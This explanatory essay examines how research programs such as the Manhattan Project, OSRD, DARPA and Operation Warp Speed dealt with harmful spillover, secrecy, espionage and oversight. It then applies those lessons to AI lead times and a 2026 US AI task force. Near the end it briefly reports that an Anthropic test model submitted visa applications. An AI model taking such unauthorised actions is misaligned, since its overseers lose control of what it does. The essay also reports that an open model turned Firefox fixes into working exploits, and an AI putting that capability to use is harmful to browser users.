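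Whether a repair helps overall depends on how many people install it. Suppose each computer has a 10 percent chance of being attacked through the flaw if nobody publishes a repair. Once the repair is public, the chance rises to 40 percent for computers without it and falls to zero for computers with it. (These numbers are invented.) If a share *a* of owners install it, the average risk is 0.4 × (1 − a), and the repair lowers the risk when:

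0.4 × (1 − a) < 0.1, so a > 0.75

With these numbers, publishing the repair does more harm than good unless more than three quarters of owners install it. If attackers already know about the flaw, the two risks are closer in size, and publishing the repair helps even if far fewer owners install it. A funder who pays only for finding and fixing flaws could therefore make hospitals with old computers less safe, though this is not an argument against repairing software.

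Tools for testing defenses can cause more direct harm. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that simulates break-ins so that organizations can find their weaknesses. Criminals use unlicensed copies for real break-ins. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation that shut down 593 internet addresses linked to these copies. The tool may still help defenders more than it helps criminals, but the seller's intention doesn't guarantee that.

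In a worse case from biology, a program to protect people from anthrax may have given an attacker training and material. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, killing five people in the United States. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's biodefense institute, which used such material to test vaccines, and concluded that one of the institute's vaccine researchers had sent the letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

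Aiming at protection is therefore not enough to keep research protective, though it still makes a difference. A dose of vaccine is of very little use to an attacker, and the danger comes from the cultures, methods and skills needed to develop it. A funder comparing two vaccine projects could prefer the one that does not require growing a dangerous organism. The same reasoning favors AI systems that repair code over those that only find flaws, though a system usually has to find flaws before it can repair them.

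### How long an early choice lasts

Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research permanently shifted American invention toward electronics and communications. A generation later, American inventors were still patenting more in those fields than they otherwise would have. The OSRD had not planned this shift; it funded radar because the military needed it quickly.

A government choosing goals for AI research might have a similar influence. If it pays for vaccine design early, it may also create companies, data and trained people that draw later researchers into the same field. The same could happen if it pays for cyberattack research first.

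But wartime priorities did not always last. Research on malaria drugs surged during the war and then fell back. Papers on penicillin went from almost none to about 450 a year at the wartime peak, then settled at around 150. Most of the lasting effect on patents came from electrical and electronic technology, which had a military customer after the war and then a huge civilian market. Malaria was no longer urgent for Americans once the troops came home. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an early push lasts when somebody keeps buying the results. Protective technologies often lack such a buyer because people lose interest in them between emergencies, as they do with vaccines between pandemics. Their funders may therefore have to keep paying.

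Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying their results today. Research is now much larger and more international than in 1940, and knowledge may spread more easily, which would make it harder for one program to change the direction of research. They also think Senator Kilgore was right to worry about concentrating the money, because the places that got the most were still ahead decades later.

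### Measuring the harm

None of these studies measures harmful spillover. Criminals don't patent their methods, and weapons programs have strong reason to hide their use of civilian ideas. Counts of patents and papers also measure activity without distinguishing good uses from bad ones.

In computer security, researchers could measure some of the harm directly by setting up decoy computers with known flaws and recording how often attackers exploit each flaw before and after a fix comes out. That would replace the invented 10 and 40 percent above with real numbers. Investigators who respond to break-ins could also record which tools the attackers used, and funders could check how many of those tools came from defensive research. The funders would need to estimate how much longer each attack would have taken without the tool, because the attacker may have been able to use another.

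Biological attacks are too rare for this. Researchers could instead give two groups a harmless task that requires similar skills, let only one group see the results of a protective project, and compare how well the groups do. The comparison would show whether the results make difficult work easier, but not whether anybody would misuse them.

A clean record would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose investigators checked 590 projects, as many as the OSRD's medical contracts, and found no misuse of any of them. If each project had the same chance *r* of leading to misuse, independently of the others, the probability of finding none would be (1 − r)⁵⁹⁰. For r = 0.5 percent:

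(1 − 0.005)⁵⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So even if 1 project in 200 led to misuse, investigators would have about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing, and they could not confidently rule out a slightly lower rate. That uncertainty would be acceptable for most research, but not for work in which a single misuse could start a pandemic.

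## What did secrecy protect, and what did it cost?

Keeping results secret can limit harmful spillover. A program can try to hide that it exists, that its goal is feasible, or how to reach the goal. The Manhattan Project tried to hide all three. It apparently succeeded against Germany and Japan, whose spies learned little, but failed against the Soviet Union, which was an American ally at the time.

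### Whether the project existed

Physicists began to censor themselves before any government asked them to. Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and gave his patent on the idea to the British navy to keep it secret. When he heard about fission in 1939, he persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back some results, but he could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. Ord reports that the French team published evidence on April 22, 1939, that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, and that German officials held a secret meeting on the subject a week later.

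Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets noticed the names of prominent American physicists and chemists disappearing from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. The best-known warning came later, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov pointed out the same disappearance in a 1942 letter to Stalin. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this. They could have published dull papers under the same names, but that would have taken up the time of people the project badly needed.

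Signs of the American program also seem to have sped up the German one slightly. By early 1942, Soviet spies had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, so the missing names no longer mattered much.

### Whether a bomb would work

Governments hesitated to pay for a bomb because nobody knew whether building one would take a few years or several decades. Ord compares their position to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that spends too little loses the money and gets no weapon.

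A government that values a bomb at three times its cost should start building one only if it thinks the chance of success is better than one in three. Before August 1945, a cautious official could reasonably have put the chance lower than that, but nobody could after Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union first expanded its bomb program in 1942 because of its spies' reports, but the program stayed small. The larger expansion began within two weeks of Hiroshima, when Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, to build a bomb.

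No security rule could have prevented this, because the Americans revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible when they used one. Once a program shows anyone its result, it can no longer hide that its goal is feasible.

### How to build one

Scientists sometimes published important results that the other side overlooked for years. In 1940, a team at Berkeley described in an American journal how it had created neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Other scientists protested that this was a serious leak, but the Soviets didn't notice the article until 1943, after their spies had told them about plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group sent its reports on plutonium to the same journal, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference, a science review.

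Szilard's biggest success may have been keeping Fermi's graphite measurements out of print, since they could have corrected the German mistake about reactors. But the Germans overlooked the published Soviet figures, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

Soviet spies were much more thorough than Soviet readers of physics journals. In 1944 the head of the Soviet program, Igor Kurchatov, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. The most valuable spies were insiders:

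- **Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist who joined the British program in 1941 and went to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. He supplied very detailed documents on the implosion bomb.
- **Theodore Hall**, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb and the purification of plutonium in October 1944.

Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money. They appealed to the good of the world, which worked better, and the Soviet Union was fighting Hitler. A security officer who looked for debts or greed would have missed the scientists recruited this way.

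Ord concludes that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs within about two months to two years. The table uses mostly his dates to show where such a range could come from.

| What the Americans or British knew | When they knew it | When the Soviet Union learned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusions of the MAUD report | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Shown in December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months |
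| Plutonium could be used in a bomb | Isolated in early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |

The last delay is longer if it is counted from May 1940, when Americans had worked out on paper that plutonium should be usable. The Soviet Union learned of this almost three years later.

### The two editions of the Smyth Report

Groves expected scientists to talk once they left the project, so he commissioned a public account of it. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the report, and the government released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, and left out implosion. Anyone who disclosed more than the report did could face prosecution. Groves wrote in the preface that the report contained all the pertinent scientific information that the government could release without harming national security (quoted in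 von Hippel, *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*).

The first edition of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons. This effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. Groves's staff later decided to leave the sentence out of the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the missing sentence in the Russian version. The translators had compared the two editions line by line, and they could tell from the deletion that the sentence was important.

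Some critics thought the report gave away too much, because a rival who knows which methods worked can skip the ones that didn't. Ord thinks it was of little use to the Soviets, who mainly used it to check what their spies had sent. It would have helped a country without spies much more.

### How much time the spies saved

Ord says historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favors two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943, 29 months before they would have learned about it from the Smyth Report.

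The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If the estimate is right, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly to five or six years. Spying could not remove most of the four-year gap, because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. According to Kurchatov, uranium they took from Germany at the end of the war let them build their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner, so it may have helped nearly as much as the stolen documents. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

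### Compartmentalization

Formal rules soon replaced the physicists' voluntary silence, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Alex Wellerstein's nuclear secrecy history, *Restricted Data*. The main rule was *compartmentalization*, under which officials told each worker only what the task required, so that a spy in one part of the project would learn little about the rest. But some people needed to know a great deal to do their jobs. No version of the rule could have kept implosion from Fuchs, because he worked on its theory.

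The rule also endangered the workers at Oak Ridge. In 1944 Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, a 26-year-old physicist, to the electromagnetic separation plant because officials there lacked current information about preventing accidents, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that most of the staff did not know what they were making. The Army had assumed that the plant was safe because it would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But the workers handled uranium dissolved in water, which slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

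Officers did not want Feynman to explain this to the staff. On Oppenheimer's advice, he told them that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant unless the staff understood the danger, and the officers gave in. Feynman told the story as entertainment about thirty years later, so he may have embellished the details. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped the plant's engineers work out how to store the material safely.

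Feynman also describes how the rule slowed work down. Young soldiers with technical training ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Some of the gain came from a better way of running several problems through the machines at once, but the soldiers helped invent the improvements after they understood the job.

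Secrecy also limited who could check the scientists' work. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a bomb might set off a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. The scientists calculated that this could not happen. They were right, but Ord points out that no outsider could review their calculations and that they had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He compares this with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos had predicted 5 megatons, but the bomb was three times as powerful because the scientists had misjudged one of its ingredients. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking that prediction too, though nobody can know whether they would have caught the mistake.

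### Eleven thousand secret patent applications

The Manhattan Project is a single case. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses patents to measure the harm from secrecy more broadly. A 1940 law let the US Patent Office stop processing an application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, for about one application in 25. An inventor who talked could lose the patent and go to prison, and could not appeal.

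Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Patents under secrecy orders eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as others from the same field and year. Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. The government canceled nearly all the orders at once, in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged later work, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents from the same field and year.

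Longer secrecy reduced later citations to patents from companies without OSRD contracts. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years afterward and then faded, so the secret ideas were not permanently forgotten. Gross thinks a generation of follow-on inventions was lost. He found no such effect for OSRD contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

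Companies that received many secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the same field again, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies without OSRD contracts. Patent records can't show whether companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents.

The evidence about sales comes from one chemical maker, Du Pont. Gross searched its product catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference was gone. Even when Du Pont didn't list a product, customers may have been able to buy something similar from another company.

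The patent secrecy orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles through later patents and millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents became more common than the others only from 1945 on. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the orders may not account for the whole effect. The test also measures what the public could read, not what spies could steal. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, and although the public knew almost nothing about that project, Kurchatov had thousands of pages on it from spies.

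### A virus sequence that anyone could read

In January 2020 scientists had a reason to publish quickly. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the new coronavirus by January 5, and a colleague in Australia posted the sequence online on January 11, without waiting for official permission. Two days later Moderna had its vaccine design, and the World Health Organization published instructions for a German group's laboratory test.

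Keeping the coronavirus's genetic sequence secret would have protected very little. The virus was already spreading, so the people with the most use for the sequence were those trying to stop it. Secrecy protected more in the case of uranium separation, because in 1942 almost everyone outside the Manhattan Project who was looking for that information was trying to build a bomb.

The vaccine companies shared the description of the problem but kept their manufacturing methods secret. That arrangement might suit other protective research, as long as the methods are not the bottleneck, which they partly were when the world needed more vaccine factories.

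### Lead time in AI

*Lead time* is how long a rival takes to reproduce a developer's advance. Ord thinks the bomb's history counts against the suggestion that AI developers should concentrate on capability first and work on safety and control shortly before their systems reach human-level general intelligence. Key ideas would leak from even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos within two months to two years, leaving almost no lead time for safety work.

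This forecast is based on one unusually successful spy service, as Ord partly concedes. The Soviets had recruited from communist groups for years, and none of the other countries came close to matching their success. He guesses that spying will remain effective anyway.

AI companies mostly try to hide their methods. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Most leading American companies also keep the weights of their best models private. But they sell access to the models, which shows everyone what is feasible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight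 models*.

R1 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download it. The time such models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of lead time. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

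Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have also measured the gap.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
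| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

The higher figures may be closer to the truth. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, so four months would become nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI use simple test setups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use. These comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally before release, so the real lead could be even longer.

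The gaps do not measure leaks alone, because a rival can also catch up by reading published papers, training on a model's answers or having the same idea. The Soviet Union took 48 months to catch up on the bomb, even with excellent spies. A gap of four to eight months is 6 to 12 times shorter, so Ord's conclusion looks stronger today than his own evidence made it, even if nobody steals anything.

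A company that wants to pause must also consider its closest competitor, which is usually another closed laboratory. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model, which scored 155.9 and 155.3 respectively on Epoch AI's index. Google reached 156.6 two weeks later. These differences are well within the index's margin of error.

Suppose a company needs a year of research to make a new system safe. To avoid being passed by a rival, it has to do at least eight months of that research before the system exists if its lead is four months, or at least four months of it if its lead is eight. A merged national project would remove the domestic competitors, but its lead over open-weight models might still be no more than four to eight months. The three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagines would use up between three eighths and three quarters of that lead.

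Some safety research has to wait, because nobody can study how a system behaves before it exists. That is a good reason to protect whatever lead there is, but a poor reason to delay work that researchers could do on today's models. It is an even worse reason to keep safety results secret, because a follower six months behind will soon face the same dangers. The engineers at Oak Ridge, for example, faced a danger that Los Alamos already understood.

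Details that help an attacker are an exception, though often a temporary one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 per release across six releases. Firefox's developers had published the code for the fixes before users could install them. They could have protected users by keeping the code private until the update was ready.

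## Who could redirect or stop the programs?

In June 1943 Harry Truman's Senate committee on waste in war spending began asking about a huge construction site near Pasco, Washington, which was the Manhattan Project's Hanford plant. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

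To change a program's course, a person has to know what it is doing and have some power over its money or orders. In 1943 Truman had some power over the Manhattan Project but knew very little about it, while many of its physicists knew what it was doing but had very little power over it.

| | Who set the goal | Who controlled the money | Who knew enough to object | Did anyone change its course? |
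|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Roosevelt, on a proposal from Bush and other scientists | The President at first, then Congress | Its own scientists and the military's liaison officers | Roosevelt expanded it in 1941, and Bush planned its closure |
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt, with a small policy group | The Army, with money that a few leaders of Congress approved on trust | Its scientists, whom officials kept out of policy | Not before Hiroshima. Truman halted further atomic bombing on August 10, 1945 |
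| DARPA | Its directors and program managers, within a military mission | Congress, every year | Outside researchers, where the work was open | Congress restricted its research in 1969 and ended a surveillance program in 2003 |
| Operation Warp Speed | The White House, HHS and the Defense Department | The two departments, with pandemic money from Congress | The FDA, company scientists and outside experts | The FDA added a safety requirement, and a new administration took over the program |

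### A policy group of six

When Bush took the British results to Roosevelt in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that in the United States, so he limited policymaking to himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

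A reasonable argument for the ban is that physicists have no special right to decide how a country uses a weapon. But only two of the six, Roosevelt and Wallace, had won an election, and Ord thinks the politicians spent very little time on the question. He would have had the government ask the scientists for written advice, which it would be free to reject, as it later did with RAND.

Congress knew even less. Groves's early money came out of general Army funds. In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and leaders of the Senate had a similar meeting in June. The leaders agreed to get the funding approved without telling other members what it was for. In the spring of 1945 a congressman threatened to ask questions in public, so the Army, which had already spent most of the money, let five members of the House Appropriations Committee visit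 Oak Ridge.

Niels Bohr got further than anybody else who wanted to change the policy. He proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to try to avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, and that Roosevelt sent him to Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a private memorandum to keep the secret and to make sure that Bohr was not leaking it. Ord points out that telling the Soviets would have lost little, because their spies already had the technology, but he is unsure whether the plan was wise given what people knew then.

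### After Germany dropped out

Many of the scientists had joined out of fear of a German bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos was speeding up.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team there, left in December 1944, when he heard that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He also had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among them. He had asked some of them why they stayed. Many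 were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and a few worried about their careers. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

That last answer supports a more sympathetic reading of 1945, in which the project still had a purpose because the government had a second enemy. Japan had attacked the United States and was still fighting. The battle for Okinawa had killed about 12,500 Americans, and the Army planned to invade Japan in November. The bomb's planners had also considered Japanese targets earlier in the war. In May 1943 the committee that supervised Groves discussed where the bomb might be used, and most of its members favored Japanese ships at Truk, a base in the Pacific.

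Ord accepts much of this. Many estimates of deaths in an invasion far exceeded the number the bombs would kill. But he argues that an invasion seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, which he traces to a verbal slip by Roosevelt in January 1943. (It is doubtful that this was a slip, since Roosevelt had raised the policy with his military chiefs about two weeks earlier.) Some officials also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it, and to impress Soviet leaders with the bomb.

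The war with Japan is a good explanation of why the government finished the bomb, but it doesn't explain why so few people got to consider how to use it.

The cost may have mattered too. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that the project had spent nearly $2 billion with no certainty of success, and that failure would lead to a relentless investigation. He suggested that outside scientists review it. Stimson assured Roosevelt that the project already had four Nobel Prize winners, and the review never took place.

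Szilard recalled that when he met Byrnes in May, Byrnes told him Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb and writes that, at best, it meant bombing civilians to win votes. The remark depends on the memory of Szilard, who strongly disagreed with Byrnes, but the March memo confirms that Byrnes worried about the cost. Neither source shows that the worry affected Truman. Still, they suggest a danger in hiding a program from the people who pay for it, because officials who have avoided questions for years have more reason to want something impressive to show at the end.

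### The Franck Report and the petition

In the spring of 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb, with Byrnes as Truman's representative. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning.

James Franck, a refugee from Germany, had joined the project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that he could put his views to someone at the top before the United States used the bomb. On June 11 he and six colleagues finished the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control, and recommended showing the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union needed four. Compton sent the report to Stimson's office with a note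 objecting that it ignored the lives the bomb might save.

The Interim Committee asked the scientists Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. They considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work. A dud would have been embarrassing, and there were very few bombs to spare.

Compton also arranged a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago in July. Only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective, and 13 percent wanted no military use at all. Another 26 percent favored a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. Scientists who chose that answer could have had either an empty bay or a city in mind, so both sides could claim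 their votes.

On July 17, Szilard and 69 others at the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full surrender terms and refused them, and to consider the risk of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord says it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The more common account is that Groves held it until August 1, while Truman was away at the Potsdam conference. According to Ord, Groves then acted against Szilard and fired many of the signers. The Allies warned Japan from Potsdam but did not mention a new kind of weapon.

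Only Truman could stop the atomic bombing at once. Groves later wrote that Truman's decision was basically not to interfere with existing plans, but on August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. The next bomb was about a week from being ready.

### Congress and the United Nations after the war

Scientists had more influence once they could speak in public. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill that would have left military officers with a large role in atomic energy. Scientists from the project organized against it and lobbied Congress, which passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. The act put atomic energy under a five-member civilian commission, whose members the Senate had to confirm. The commission had to keep a new joint committee of 18 members of Congress fully informed.

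Congress now had the knowledge it had lacked during the war, but it did not use it to restrain the weapons program. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. This time the opponents had official positions and access to secret information. But Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed for the program, and Truman approved it in January 1950.

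International control failed as well. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. Under the plan, no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further.

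Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and find that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be shallow or cynical. They also think that secrecy may have done harm, and that technical experts need political skill to have much influence. In 1944, Roosevelt could have told Stalin about the bomb on his own authority. By 1946, control depended on an agreement between governments that distrusted each other, one of which was already working to catch up.

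### Closing, restricting and canceling the other programs

The OSRD had a more orderly end. Bush regarded the agency as temporary and began planning to close it in 1944, before the war was won. Congress had little part in creating it, because Roosevelt approved it after a single meeting and its first money came from his discretionary budget. Gross and Sampat explain that earlier proposals for large-scale federal research had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability. The approaching war forced a settlement.

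Closing the OSRD reopened the argument over who should control federal science funding. In 1947 Truman vetoed a bill for a national science foundation because part-time members from outside government would have controlled it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started only in 1950, with a director appointed by the president. Planned closure kept an emergency agency from becoming permanent, but it left a gap of several years that military agencies partly filled.

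**DARPA** has to ask Congress for money every year, and Congress has used that power to set broad limits on its research. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield added a rule to a defense bill that the Pentagon could pay only for research with a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording the next year, but DARPA's managers kept looking for projects they could defend as military, and the agency handed a group of university materials laboratories to the NSF. Mansfield succeeded in narrowing DARPA's work, but he also wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research, and they took over only part of what DARPA dropped.

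Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program that began in 2002, aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in records such as travel bookings and purchases. Newspapers reported on it that November, and the public objected to the government searching ordinary people's records. The program's director, John Poindexter, had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, which added to the distrust. In 2003 Congress first restricted the program and then ended its funding. But a classified part of the law let some of the work continue, and in 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that several of the tools had moved to an intelligence agency under new names. It is therefore unclear how much of the research Congress stopped.

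The FDA could refuse to authorize **Operation Warp Speed**'s vaccines. In October 2020 it asked companies for about two months of safety data after the last dose before it would authorize a vaccine. The White House objected because this made authorization before the November election practically impossible. The FDA kept the requirement, and the delay probably made the vaccines easier to trust. The Biden administration took over in January 2021, replaced Slaoui and dropped the program's name, but it kept the contracts and soon ordered 200 million more doses. It could easily have abandoned its predecessor's favorite project, but people were lining up for the vaccines.

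The government later cut support for the underlying technology. In August 2025, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Donald Trump, who had started Warp Speed, was president again. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections like COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers disagreed because the vaccines had prevented a great many deaths, even though vaccinated people could still catch the virus.

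### Two ways to fail

A government can fail to stop a dangerous program or stop a useful one for a bad reason, and reducing the risk of one failure tends to increase the risk of the other. If Congress could have ended the Manhattan Project by an open vote, it might have done so in 1943 for reasons unrelated to an arms race. If nobody could cancel vaccine projects, Kennedy could not have done so, but the government also could not end projects that were failing.

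How sure an official should be before stopping a program depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the program is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is dangerous and continues, and *B* the benefit lost if it is useful and somebody stops it. Stopping is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B, so p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, an official should stop the program only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, a 1 percent chance of danger is enough. A temporary pause loses less of the benefit than a cancellation, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

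The mRNA projects were at an early stage, so a bad vaccine would have had to get through years of trials before it could hurt many people. That is a strong reason to let them continue until the evidence is in. Nobody could reverse the use of the bomb. The obvious arrangement is to make it hard to end ordinary protective research without published reasons, and easier to pause a program whose next step could be catastrophic. People would still disagree about which programs belong in each category. Kennedy's department cited safety and effectiveness when it cancelled the projects, and elected governments are entitled to change priorities, so the main benefit of published reasons would be that critics could check them.

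### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his name for AI). Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The chairman, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* So it resembles Roosevelt's policy group more than any of the four programs.

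The membership is wider than Roosevelt's but comes mostly from the administration, including Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The outside participants are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to Hindustan Times. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also a member, had already called AI leaders' warnings about human survival alarmist.

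Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. Its members then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to give Trump a report on subjects that include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, they can extend the work or pass it to an agency, and they will leave companies with the main responsibility for managing risks.

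A deadline is useful only if someone has to act when it arrives. The decision to close the OSRD meant moving its people and contracts elsewhere. But if this task force closes on time, the companies will carry on as before.

The AI task force's leaders have at least warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Their first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.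 Those agencies can punish a company for breaking existing law, but that power does not let them stop research that is dangerous but lawful.

The Justice Department announced an AI task force on November 5. Its members are to coordinate investigations and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

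On December 3 officials met six companies that had signed the September accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but each company will hire its own auditor, whereas Pfizer could not choose the regulator that reviewed its vaccine, the FDA.

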